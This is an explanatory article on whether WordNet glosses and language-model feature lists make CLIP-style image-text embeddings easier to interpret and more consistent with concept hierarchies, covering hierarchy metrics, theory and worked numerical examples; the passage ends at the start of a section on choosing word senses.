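# Do ontology-based text descriptions make image-text embeddings easier to interpret and more consistent with a concept hierarchy?

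## Image-text embeddings, WordNet and the question

An image-text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for an image or a piece of text. The models that produce these embeddings have one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. For example, a photograph of a cat and its caption, "a cat asleep on a sofa", should have nearly the same vector. Image search, captioning and classification all use these vectors.

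The individual numbers in an embedding have no labels, so nobody can read directly from them how a model has arranged animals and vehicles. A researcher can instead write a text about a concept, encode it, and see which other vectors lie nearby. The text may be a bare class name such as "cat", or it may come from a language model that lists what a cat looks like or from an ontology, which is a formal description of a domain's concepts and the relations between them. Richer texts might give positions that are easier to interpret and fit a human classification better, or they might move the vectors without improving either.

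### How CLIP matches images and texts

The best-known model of this type is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They gathered the pairs using a list of 500,000 queries, mostly frequent words and article names from English Wikipedia, and added entries from WordNet, a lexical database described below. WordNet had some influence on the choice of CLIP's training images, but only as a source of search terms.

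Training works on batches. Given N image-text pairs, the model computes N image vectors and N text vectors and compares every image with every text. The comparison is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. (Cosine distance is 1 minus this number.) Of the N × N similarities, N belong to true pairs and training raises them; the other N² − N belong to mismatched pairs and training lowers them. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes just over a billion mismatches per batch.

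More exactly, the loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with N texts as the options, and each text as a question with N images as the options. Write $c_{ij}$ for the similarity of image i and text j, and s for a scale factor that the model also learns. Then the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s c_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s c_{ji}}}\right].$$

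The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the only supervision is which text came with which image. The formula doesn't include categories, so any hierarchy in the vectors is a by-product. If a batch contains two cat photographs, the caption of the second counts as a wrong answer for the first, just as a caption about a truck does.

After training, the same machinery can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to sort. This is zero-shot classification: encode one text per class, encode the image, and pick the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions (real models use hundreds), that the class vectors are cat = (0.6, 0.8), dog = (1, 0) and truck = (−0.6, 0.8), and that a photograph has the vector (0.8, 0.6). All four have length 1, so the cosine is just the sum of products:

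| Class | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| dog | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| truck | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.00 |

The answer is cat. Multiplying each similarity by s, exponentiating, and dividing by the total gives probabilities. With s = 10, these are about 0.83 for cat and 0.17 for dog. CLIP's training caps s at 100, where the probability of cat is almost 1. With this method, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This matched a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, trained on 1.28 million labelled examples.

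The class vectors can also be compared with each other. In the example, the similarity is 0.60 between cat and dog, 0.28 between cat and truck, and −0.60 between dog and truck. Classification does not use these similarities directly, but they are the only input to a hierarchy built over the classes, and they change with the choice of text.

### Words, senses and broader concepts

A class name alone is often a poor text to embed because it can mean several things. Radford and colleagues found this problem in ImageNet, which has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. The text encoder returns the same vector for both classes because its input is "crane" in each case.

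WordNet lists each meaning of a word separately. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began it in 1985, and its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993) explain in *Introduction to WordNet* that the synsets {board, plank} and {board, committee} are enough for a reader of English to tell the two meanings of "board" apart. Where no good synonym exists, a short definition, called a gloss, identifies the meaning. For "crane", Open English Wordnet, a community-maintained successor, has one noun entry for a machine that "lifts and moves heavy objects" and another for a "large long-necked wading bird of marshes and plains".

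Synsets also link to broader synsets, called hypernyms. A synset y is a hypernym of x if native speakers accept "an x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, a maple is a plant. It also runs in only one direction, so a tree is not a kind of maple. The WordNet output *Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun crane* lists the machine under "lifting device" and the bird under "wading bird". It also includes the writers Stephen Crane and Hart Crane, whom WordNet marks as instances of a writer and a poet because an individual person is not a kind of writer.

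WordNet's glosses don't always describe what a concept looks like, which limits their use with images. Miller and colleagues distinguish constructive definitions, which would let someone build the concept from scratch, from differential ones, which only have to separate it from other senses of the word. WordNet's glosses are differential, written for people who already know the concept. Some still describe appearance, as the one for the bird does, though it also mentions marshes and plains, which are background. Others describe nothing visible, such as one of the glosses for "kitty". The word has four noun senses in the WordNet entry that SABDA's *Word Study* reprints. Two concern money at stake in a game, one is a kitten, and one is the domestic cat. The gloss for the last sense, as wordnet.dk gives it, is "informal terms referring to a domestic cat", which separates it from the other senses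 but describes the words rather than the animal.

A lexical database such as WordNet is looser than a formal ontology. The main study of the question, *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026), uses three formal or semi-formal resources as reference hierarchies: SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO. SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, starts from general concepts and states facts about them in a logical language, for instance that every country has a capital. Its maintainers have mapped it to all of WordNet. OpenCyc is the free part, now discontinued, of Cyc, a large hand-built base of common-sense knowledge. It also uses logic. *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology* gives the example "(genls Cat Animal)", from which the system concludes that whatever holds of all animals holds of cats. Because OpenCyc's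 units are concepts, it separates the meanings of homonyms, and ConceptNet's *en crane (n)* page links to two of its concepts, Crane_Bird and Crane_MotorizedDevice. YAGO combines WordNet's hierarchy with the much larger stock of people, places and things in Wikipedia.

Schwalbe and colleagues keep only the parent links from all three, counting both subclasses and instances. YAGO's upper levels come from WordNet, so it is not a fully independent test of vectors made from WordNet text.

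### One vector for one concept

To compare a model with an ontology, each concept needs a place in the model's space. The usual choice is a concept embedding, a single vector that averages over examples of the concept. If Spec(C) is a set of images or texts that specify concept C, and F is the encoder, then

$$e(C) = \underset{x \in \mathrm{Spec}(C)}{\mathrm{mean}}\; F(x).$$

When a concept is described only by its class name, the set contains one text and the mean is simply that text's embedding. Adding synonyms, a gloss and a dozen visual features gives the set many texts. The section "Turning a concept into text and then into a vector" covers how to write and combine them.

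Schwalbe and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this. The first is that a single point can represent a concept. The embeddings of cat images form a cloud, and if the cloud is stretched or falls into separate clumps (say, cat faces and whole cats), its mean can lie where there are hardly any cat images. Citing earlier work on vision networks, they judge that a single vector is usually a good approximation. But they also list scattered and overlapping clouds among the possible reasons why a hierarchy built from means fails to reproduce a model's predictions.

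The second assumption is that concept C is more similar to C′ than to C″ exactly when its embedding is closer to that of C′ than to that of C″. CLIP's training objective rewards closeness between an image and its caption. It does not require captions about related things to be close to each other, although the assumption seems natural because CLIP uses cosine similarity for both training and classification. *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping group, calls a version of this assumption very strong and "by no means guaranteed". It supports the assumption by analogy with word vectors, where king minus queen is close to man minus woman, and with similar arithmetic in image networks.

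Another mismatch is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so "cat" is as close to "animal" as "animal" is to "cat", while the "is a" relation has a direction. In logical notation, P is a parent of C if C(v) implies P(v) for every v, and no single distance can express that. Both papers get around this by merging the closest concepts step by step and using the mean of each group as the embedding of its parent, so the direction comes from the merging procedure. A group of similar things is a reasonable candidate for a broader concept, but the grouping doesn't identify what they have in common.

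### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Keser and colleagues illustrate that last point with four classes: cat, dog, frog and horse. One tree groups them by biology and separates the frog from the three mammals. Another groups them by the usual background of their photographs, which puts cat and dog together as indoor animals. They call the second grouping a Clever Hans effect, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.

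Such a model could classify perfectly well. Take two invented dimensions again, with the first running from outdoors (negative) to indoors (positive), and let the second separate the animals within each setting:

- cat = (0.8, 0.6)
- dog = (0.8, −0.6)
- frog = (−0.8, 0.6)
- horse = (−0.8, −0.6)

If every test image lies close to its own class vector, zero-shot accuracy is 100%, even when the class vectors don't fit the concept hierarchy. Here cat and dog have a similarity of 0.28, as do frog and horse, while cat and horse are at −1, so any clustering of these vectors puts the horse with the frog rather than with the other mammals. This would lower accuracy only if the test set included unusual pictures. A cat on a lawn, for example, might have the vector (−0.6, 0.8), whose similarity is 0 to cat and 0.96 to frog, and would be classified as a frog. A test set in which all cats are indoors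 contains no such picture.

Accuracy is how well the model tells classes apart. Plausibility is how well the grouping agrees with a human ontology. Here it is poor, since a biologist would not put horses with frogs ("Scoring a tree against an ontology" explains how to score this agreement). Faithfulness is how well the tree, as an explanation, reproduces what the model itself does. One can test this by classifying images with the tree, starting at the top and taking the branch at each fork whose vector is closest to the image's.

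The background tree passes on the four animals. Its top two vectors are (1, 0) for indoors and (−1, 0) for outdoors, and it sends every image to the correct branch. The biological tree instead has one branch for frog and one for mammals. The mammal vector is the mean of cat, dog and horse, rescaled to length 1, which is (0.8, −0.6). A horse image has a similarity of −0.28 to that vector and 0.28 to the frog vector, so the tree sends it to the frog branch, even though the model classifies it correctly without the tree. People would find the biological tree more sensible, but it describes this model less accurately, and someone who trusted it would not suspect that the model groups the animals by background.

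These properties are easy to confuse in practice. Keser and colleagues used a tree's accuracy on human-labelled images to indicate how well it fits human ideas, and named comparison with an ontology as an alternative they had not yet tried. The background tree above would get a perfect score for agreement with people under the accuracy test. In the later paper, Schwalbe and colleagues measure agreement with ontologies separately, which makes it possible to ask whether a better text improves one property while worsening another.

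The question is whether text from WordNet or a language model improves accuracy, plausibility or faithfulness compared with the class name alone. Testing this requires keeping the model, classes and test images fixed and changing only the text from which each class gets its vector. The prompt template must also stay fixed, because it can affect accuracy even when it adds no information about the class. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by replacing the bare label with "A photo of a {label}."

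## Where the hierarchy in the embeddings comes from

CLIP's embeddings already have some hierarchy without glosses or lists of features. How much these descriptions can help depends on how strong that hierarchy is and where it comes from.

### An early test with nested captions

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, looked for the hierarchy through entailment: a photograph that fits "goat" must also fit "animal", but not the other way round. Earlier researchers had built this relation into training, with losses that pushed the vectors of narrower concepts into a cone behind the broader one. Alper and Averbuch-Elor took CLIP as it was. As the root of the hierarchy they chose the vector of the empty string, because an empty caption could accompany almost any image. Distance from this root, r, measures how specific a text is.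 To judge whether e′ falls under e, they used the angle between the step from r to e and the step from e to e′,

$$\Xi_r(e,e') = \angle\,(e-r,\; e'-e).$$

A small angle means that e′ lies further out in roughly the same direction. Swapping e and e′ changes the angle, so this measure is asymmetric, unlike cosine similarity.

Their dataset, HierarCaps, gives each photograph four captions of increasing detail, starting for example with "animal", "goat" and "goat on island". On the 1,000 test photographs, the base-size CLIP model's ordering of captions by distance from the root had a correlation of 0.89 with the true order, where 1 is perfect. MERU, a model with hierarchy built into its training, reached 0.79. But the more detailed captions are also longer, and a long text may lie further from an empty one whatever it describes. HyperLex, a harder test that uses single words, scores how far one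 word entails another. The same CLIP model's angles had a rank correlation of 0.44 with those scores, and a larger model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, reached only 0.06. Fine-tuning on 73,000 sets of nested captions raised these figures to 0.51 and 0.37. On this evidence, CLIP's hierarchy was real but uneven, and the tests didn't show where it came from.

### Hierarchical Angular Separation

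Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, dropped the root vector and the direction and tested a simpler property. A concept should lie closer to everything below it in the hierarchy than to anything on another branch. They call this Hierarchical Angular Separation, or HAS. Write $h_u$ for the vector of concept u. HAS holds if, for every u that has concepts below it, every descendant v of u and every off-branch concept w,

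$$\cos(h_u,h_v) > \cos(h_u,h_w).$$

"Off-branch" leaves out the ancestors of u as well as its descendants, since "mammal" ought to be close to "animal".

The HAS violation percentage measures how far a set of vectors falls short. For each u, take the similarity of its least similar descendant, $s_u$, and count the off-branch concepts that are at least that similar to u:

$$\text{HAS-Viol}(u) = \frac{\#\{w \text{ off-branch}: \cos(h_u,h_w) \ge s_u\}}{\#\{w \text{ off-branch}\}} \times 100\%.$$

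Suppose a small tree has animals and vehicles, and the similarities to "mammal" are as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Concept | Relation to mammal | Similarity to mammal |
|---|---|---|
| cat | descendant | 0.90 |
| dog | descendant | 0.85 |
| horse | descendant | 0.60 |
| frog | off-branch | 0.65 |
| vehicle | off-branch | 0.30 |
| car | off-branch | 0.25 |
| truck | off-branch | 0.20 |

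The threshold is horse's similarity, 0.60. Of the four off-branch concepts, only frog exceeds it, so the violation is 25%. If horse's similarity were 0.20, all four would exceed the threshold and the violation would be 100%. To limit the influence of such outliers, Nguyen and colleagues ignored roughly the least similar 5% of descendants when they measured real models.

A low figure doesn't guarantee a faithful tree. In the earlier example of a model that groups four animals by background, the mammal vector has a similarity of −0.28 to horse, the least similar mammal, and −1 to frog, so mammal has no violations. Yet horse images still go down the frog branch of the biological tree. HAS compares how similar other concepts are to the broader concept, whereas classification compares how similar concepts are to the image.

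### Images have it before training, text does not

Nguyen and colleagues measured HAS on the ImageNet training images, using WordNet to place the 1,000 classes under 375 broader concepts. They computed each broader concept's vector by averaging over the images of all classes below it.

This averaging can make vectors look hierarchical even if they mean nothing, because every labrador image contributes to both "labrador" and "dog" and so pulls the two averages together. When the researchers replaced the image vectors with random noise, the violation percentage was only 1.2%, which would suggest an almost perfect hierarchy. They therefore split each class's images into two halves, computing the broader concept from one half and the concepts compared with it from the other. This raised the figure for noise to 76%. Chance is above 50% here because the threshold is the lowest value among several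 descendants. With m descendants and random vectors, an unrelated concept falls below all of them only once in m + 1 cases, so with three descendants it violates the ordering 75% of the time.

Another advantage survives the split. The average of any group of classes tends to lie near the members of that group, including a group that someone has drawn by lot. Each type of vector therefore needs its own control, the same tree with the classes shuffled among its leaves:

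| Image vectors | HAS violation | With classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP image encoder | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random noise | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The first row uses no neural network and represents each image as a list of 150,528 colour values. Related classes still resemble each other enough to halve the violations. The reason is an open question, but an average of raw pixels retains little except colour and layout, so backgrounds such as water or grass probably contribute, which would be the same shortcut as in the four-animal example. An encoder with random weights leaves the structure roughly unchanged, and six untrained encoders of different designs and sizes all scored between 27.6% and 29.6%. Training then reduces the violations to about a tenth of the control. A separate taxonomy of 200 bird species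 gave similar results, with 3.8% for trained CLIP against 41.2% after shuffling.

Before training, text vectors reflect the hierarchy less well than image vectors because the word "dog" is not spelled like "labrador". Untrained text encoders had many violations of the hierarchy at every depth of the tree, and trained ones had few. Nguyen and colleagues found the same contrast in several sizes of CLIP and in two newer models, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. In all of them, the text vectors acquire their hierarchy during training, while the image vectors have a rough version from the start.

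### How captions carry the hierarchy into text

An image of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Because the caption "dog" appears with images of every breed, the loss pulls its vector towards the vectors of all those images, and it settles near their average. The vector for "animal" settles near the average of a wider set of images that includes the dogs. The text vectors therefore end up arranged like the image vectors.

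To make this precise, Nguyen and colleagues analysed a simplified version of training. The image vectors stay fixed, each of M concepts has its own adjustable text vector, and a penalty with strength λ keeps the text vectors short. Let N be the number of images, $N_k$ the number with caption k, $\bar z_k$ the average vector of those images and $\bar z$ the average over all images. For CLIP's loss with a strong penalty, the best text vector for concept k is approximately

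$$a_k \approx \frac{N_k}{\lambda}\left(\bar z_k - \xi_k\,\bar z\right), \qquad \xi_k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{N}{2MN_k}.$$

The factor in front changes only the vector's length. The vector points in the direction of the average of the concept's images minus a multiple of the average of all images.

Take three classes with equally many images and average vectors labrador = (1, 0.2), corgi = (0.8, 0.4) and truck = (−0.6, 0.6). The dog images average (0.9, 0.3) and all images together (0.4, 0.4). With ξ = 1 throughout, for simplicity, the text vectors point along these directions:

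- dog: (0.5, −0.1)
- labrador: (0.6, −0.2)
- corgi: (0.4, 0)
- truck: (−1, 0.2)

The text vector for dog has a similarity of 0.99 to labrador, 0.98 to corgi and −1 to truck, although nobody gave the model a list of breeds. In the formula, every text vector moves away from the overall image average, which could also explain the "modality gap", CLIP's tendency to place images and texts in separate regions of the space.

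The size of ξ depends on how often captions name a concept. It is 1 for a concept named in the average number of captions, N/M, and 5.5 for one named a tenth as often. At 5.5, the term that all concepts share can outweigh the part that is specific to the concept. If no caption names a concept, only the shared term remains, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that all such concepts receive the same vector. For example, if captions never mention "aardwolf", a mammal, or "velocipede", a vehicle, then "mammal" is equally close to both, which counts as a violation. A real text encoder is less rigid because it builds its vectors from words and parts of words, so descriptions could help by explaining a rare name in words that captions do use.

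The theorem uses the formula to bound the violation percentage among the best text vectors. For every broader concept below the root, this percentage is, with high probability, at most the percentage of off-branch concepts that violate the ordering among the image vectors or come within a margin τ of violating it. The margin grows with the variation among images of the same class and with the length of the overall image average, relative to the shortest concept average.

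The conditions are strict:

- The image vectors don't change, whereas CLIP trains both encoders together.
- Every caption names the image's class or one of its ancestors.
- The captions for a concept draw equally on all classes below it, and the concept's image vector is exactly the average of those classes.
- For CLIP's own loss, λ must be large. For a simpler, linear loss that the paper also analyses, any positive λ will do.

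Wording has no effect in this model either, so it makes no difference that "polar bear" contains the word "bear". The theorem also doesn't cover a gloss that was never used as a caption.

The theorem guarantees nothing for real ImageNet vectors. The margin τ is above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so every off-branch concept counts as a near-violation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore directly computed the best text vectors for the linear loss. With trained CLIP image vectors, the violation percentage was 2.95% for images and 9.6% for text. With untrained image vectors, it was 25.6% and 27.1%. Most of the order in the images therefore carries over to the text, with some new errors. The bound is loose because it allows for shifts in any direction, while the actual shifts all run along the same line, away from the overall image average, and largely cancel in similarity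 comparisons. In a synthetic hierarchy, the violations disappeared even with a much weaker penalty than the proof requires.

### Changing which captions go with which images

If this mechanism is right, the hierarchy should depend on which images the broad names are paired with, and not only on whether those names appear in the data. Nguyen and colleagues first tested this in the direct calculation. They kept the image vectors and the frequency of every caption but shuffled the broader names among the images, so that "dog" might accompany a truck. Text violations rose from 9.6% to 54% with trained CLIP image vectors, and from 27% to 62% with untrained ones.

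They then dropped the simplifications and trained both encoders of a small CLIP model from scratch, on 1.28 million ImageNet images for 32 passes through the data. Each image kept one caption throughout, a concept name inside a standard phrase. Only the choice of name differed between the three versions:

- *Path-consistent*: the name of the class or of one of its ancestors, drawn at random with equal chances.
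- *Leaf-only*: always the name of the class.
- *Permuted*: the path-consistent captions, with the broader names shuffled among images whose captions were at the same depth of the tree.

Path-consistent captions gave the fewest text violations from the first pass onwards. Leaf-only captions reduced violations less, and violations stayed high with permuted captions. The permuted captions use each name exactly as often as the path-consistent ones, so the difference between the two must come from how the names are paired.

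The leaf-only result goes beyond the simplified theory, in which all the broader concepts would share one vector because no caption names them. Shared words are a likely reason for the difference, since captions about brown bears and polar bears also teach a text encoder something about "bear". It is less clear how much hierarchy ordinary web captions provide. WordNet puts "placental" and "carnivore" between "dog" and "mammal". If every level on the path is equally likely to be named, these words appear in captions for a labrador as often as "dog" does, but people rarely use them to caption photos of pets. The formula for ξ suggests that these intermediate concepts would get poor text vectors from web data, but the retraining experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary how often each level occurs.

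### Right angles between broad and narrow concepts

HAS concerns only which similarities are larger. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a more exact geometry, for language models rather than CLIP. A language model predicts the next word by comparing a vector for the context with a vector g(y) for each word y. Adding a vector v to the context changes the log-odds of word $y_1$ over word $y_0$ by

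$$v \cdot \left(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\right).$$

Now let v stand for "animal". Adding it should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour birds over mammals, or the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird". All animal words must therefore have the same dot product with v. From this Park and colleagues derive hierarchical orthogonality: the vector of a broad concept is perpendicular to the difference between any two of its subconcepts, and also to the step from itself to a subconcept,

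$$v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}) = 0, \qquad v_{\text{animal}} \cdot (v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

For example, animal = (1, 0), bird = (1, 0.5) and mammal = (1, −0.5) satisfy both equations. The first coordinate represents what all animals share, and the second separates birds from mammals.

They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, with 593 noun and 364 verb synsets from WordNet. For each synset, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words had projections near 1 on that vector, as the theory requires, and random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the projections of the remaining words also fell to about 0, so the estimated vectors capture meaning.

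The right angles are weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog article, argues that such results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and its LessWrong version reports the same geometry in untrained word vectors after the standard rescaling. A reply under a related post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, disputes that high dimension alone is responsible, but concedes that nonsense concepts also give right angles if one set of words contains the other, as when {dog, sandwich, running} is part of {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

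A calculation with plain averages shows why. Suppose the six words have random, nearly perpendicular unit vectors. Let p be the average of all six and c the average of the first three. Then p · p ≈ 6/36 = 1/6 and c · p ≈ 3/18 = 1/6, so (c − p) · p ≈ 0. The right angle comes from the overlap between the two sets of words, just as shared images made random noise look hierarchical under HAS. Testing whether the angle reflects meaning requires estimating the broad and narrow concepts from different words.

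The same problem affects a measurement on CLIP. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, found that the step from a broader concept to a narrower one was close to perpendicular to the broader concept's vector for ImageNet images, while random pairings were not. But they computed each broader concept as the average of its children. The steps from an average to its members always sum to zero, so their dot products with the average also sum to zero, whatever the images show. Random pairings don't have this constraint, so they are a weak control. The step also can't be exactly perpendicular for CLIP's text vectors after rescaling to length 1. If the broader concept's vector p and the narrower concept's vector c both have length 1, then (c − p) · p = 0 implies c · p = 1, which makes them identical. HAS allows vectors of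 equal length, so it suits CLIP better.

### Hierarchy from words alone

Language models never see images, so any hierarchy in their vectors must have another source. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to which words appear near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word i and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which i and j occur close together. The statistic

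$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

is positive when two words occur together more often than chance. In their text data, its average fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the words in WordNet: "tree" occurs with "plant" more than with "organism". The vectors of word2vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, follow from the main eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the directions along which the words differ most.

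A case with four words shows how a hierarchy results. Let flower and tree be plants, and bird and fish animals. Give each word a value of 1 with itself, a with its sibling and b with the two words on the other branch, where a > b > 0. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues, with numbers for a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, are:

| Pattern over (flower, tree, bird, fish) | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1): all alike | 1 + a + 2b | 1.9 |
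| (1, 1, −1, −1): plants against animals | 1 + a − 2b | 1.1 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0): flower against tree | 1 − a | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1): bird against fish | 1 − a | 0.5 |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones exactly when a > b, that is, when siblings occur together more often than words from different branches. Nava and Wyart proved a general version for regular binary trees, in which broad divisions come before finer ones. They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. The main directions of both the word2vec and Gemma 2B vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. They left out words with more than one meaning within the vocabulary they studied, so the test doesn't cover the "crane" problem.

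Their model also reproduces the near-right angles that Park and colleagues reported, using only co-occurrence and assuming nothing about what the vectors are for. To reduce the overlap, they estimated each concept from its own random sample of 70% of its words. This helps only partly, because about 70% of the words in a narrow concept's sample also appear in the broader concept's sample.

Nava and Wyart did not test CLIP, and the retraining experiment shows that CLIP doesn't need word co-occurrence to form a hierarchy. Each caption in that experiment contained only one concept name, yet the text vectors still became hierarchical when names and images matched. Web captions often contain several related words, however, so CLIP's text encoder could learn both from the images and from which words occur together. This second source might help explain why hierarchies built from text match ontologies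 slightly better than those built from images ("What the comparisons with ontologies found"). We would not expect that difference if the hierarchy were only transferred from images, because in the direct calculation the text vectors had more violations than the image vectors they came from.

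## Turning a concept into text and then into a vector

A text encoder returns a vector for any string, even one that was never used as a caption. To represent a concept as a vector, a researcher must therefore choose which texts to encode and how to merge their vectors. Schwalbe and colleagues compared three methods, which take their texts from WordNet, a language model, or both. One of their concepts was kitty.n.04, WordNet's label for the fourth noun sense of "kitty", the domestic cat.

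### Names and glosses from WordNet

The WordNet recipe has three templates: one text for each synonym, one sentence that joins all the synonyms, and one text with the gloss. With only two of the synonyms for kitty.n.04, to keep the list short, the texts are:

- a photo of a kitty
- a photo of a pussycat
- a photo showing a kitty, also described as a pussycat
- a photo of informal terms referring to a domestic cat

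The concept embedding is the plain average of their vectors. Adjectives use a different template, "a photo of something that is", followed by the gloss.

A synset with n synonyms (two or more) gives n + 2 texts. Only one contains the gloss, and the others name the concept. The gloss therefore has a weight of 1/(n + 2), which is a quarter here and a seventh for a synset with five synonyms. Such a "WordNet description" is mostly a list of names, so if it does better than the bare class name, the synonyms may explain more of the improvement than the definition does. For kitty.n.04 the low weight is probably an advantage, because the phrase "informal terms" in its gloss doesn't describe anything visible in a photograph.

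### Visual features from a language model

The second recipe comes from Menon and Vondrick's (2022) *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, for useful features to distinguish a category in a photo. Their prompt ended with a hyphen, so the model continued with a bulleted list that a program could split into lines. Putting one or two worked examples before the question made the format more reliable. They used a lemur as an example, with seven features, such as "long tail" and "clawed hands and feet", that GPT-3 had also written.

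Schwalbe and colleagues put the question to Meta's Llama 3 model. Their prompt gives the lemur example and a second worked example, a television with eight features, including a power cord and a remote control. It then asks about the new concept and lists the concept's WordNet synonyms and gloss, so that the model describes the right sense of the word. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to 0 to make the list reproducible. Each line of the answer becomes one text in the average.

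For kitty.n.04, Llama 3 listed nine features. Some, such as "pointed ears" and "large eyes with vertical pupils", would help distinguish a cat from other animals. Others are less useful. "Small to medium-sized mammal" also fits a rabbit, the tail description covers both long, fluffy tails and short, stubby ones, and retractable claws are usually hidden. Another feature is whiskers on the ears as well as the face, and the last is that cats love napping. Although "kitty" can also mean a pot of money, the list describes a cat, so the synonyms and gloss were enough to settle the meaning.

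In this recipe, the texts contain only features, not the concept's name. Menon and Vondrick instead included the name in every text, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", because many features are relative. For example, a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. More recent methods also include the name. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) joins each feature to the usual class prompt. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) uses the form "A photo of {class} with {concept}" and prompts the language model for concepts that are ideally no longer than six words.

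The missing name makes one result hard to interpret. Schwalbe and colleagues tested the three recipes on 13 models, including several sizes of CLIP and the newer SigLIP, and feature lists alone gave significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than lists with WordNet text. They concluded that visual features are not enough to identify a concept. But nearly all the WordNet texts contain the concept's name, and the feature texts don't. To compare the sources fairly, one would have to add the name to both lists or remove it from both. (The section "What the comparisons with ontologies found" covers which recipe gave the better tree.)

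### Weights in the combined average

The combined recipe pools both lists and gives every text the same weight, so the longer list counts for more. With four WordNet texts and nine features, the features make up 9/13 of the average, or 69%. If w is the average of the $n_w$ WordNet vectors and f the average of the $n_f$ feature vectors, the result is

$$e = \frac{n_w\,w + n_f\,f}{n_w + n_f}.$$

Suppose that w = (0.6, 0.8) and f = (1, 0), again with invented numbers. The similarity between these two averages is 0.60, and the combined vector moves between them as the number of synonyms changes:

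| WordNet texts | Features | Combined vector | Similarity to w | Similarity to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (two synonyms) | 9 | (0.88, 0.25) | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 7 (five synonyms) | 9 | (0.83, 0.35) | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| equal shares | equal shares | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.89 | 0.89 |

These weights depend on how many synonyms WordNet lists and how long the language model's answer is, not on a deliberate choice. Both vary between concepts, so the vectors for two related animals could end up further apart just because one animal has more names. Menon and Vondrick also found that GPT-3 occasionally listed the same feature twice, which would double that feature's weight in a plain average.

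A simple remedy is to average each source separately and then take the midpoint, as in the last row of the table. Schwalbe and colleagues combine text with images this way, averaging one text vector with one image vector regardless of the number of photographs. They weight the phrases within the text equally. The earlier method they adapted gave extra weight to the phrase with the concept's name, which they considered unnecessary after adding synonyms.

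Averaging the vectors also hides which feature made an image match. Menon and Vondrick therefore compared the image with each text separately and averaged the similarities, so that a user could read off the contribution of "stripes" or "claws". The two methods are closer than they look. If the image vector x and the text vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$ all have length 1, and m is the average of the text vectors, then

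$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x\cdot d_i = x\cdot m, \qquad \cos(x,m) = \frac{x\cdot m}{\|m\|}.$$

The scores differ only by the length of m, which depends on how similar the texts are to each other. If the average similarity between two different texts is ρ, then

$$\|m\|^2 = \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}.$$

For nine texts, the averaged vector has length 0.95 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.75 when ρ = 0.5. Averaging the similarities therefore puts a class with varied descriptions at a disadvantage, and using the cosine with the averaged vector corrects for this. Either method can provide classification scores, but building a hierarchy by clustering requires one vector per concept, so it has to use the averaged vectors.

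### Choosing the right sense

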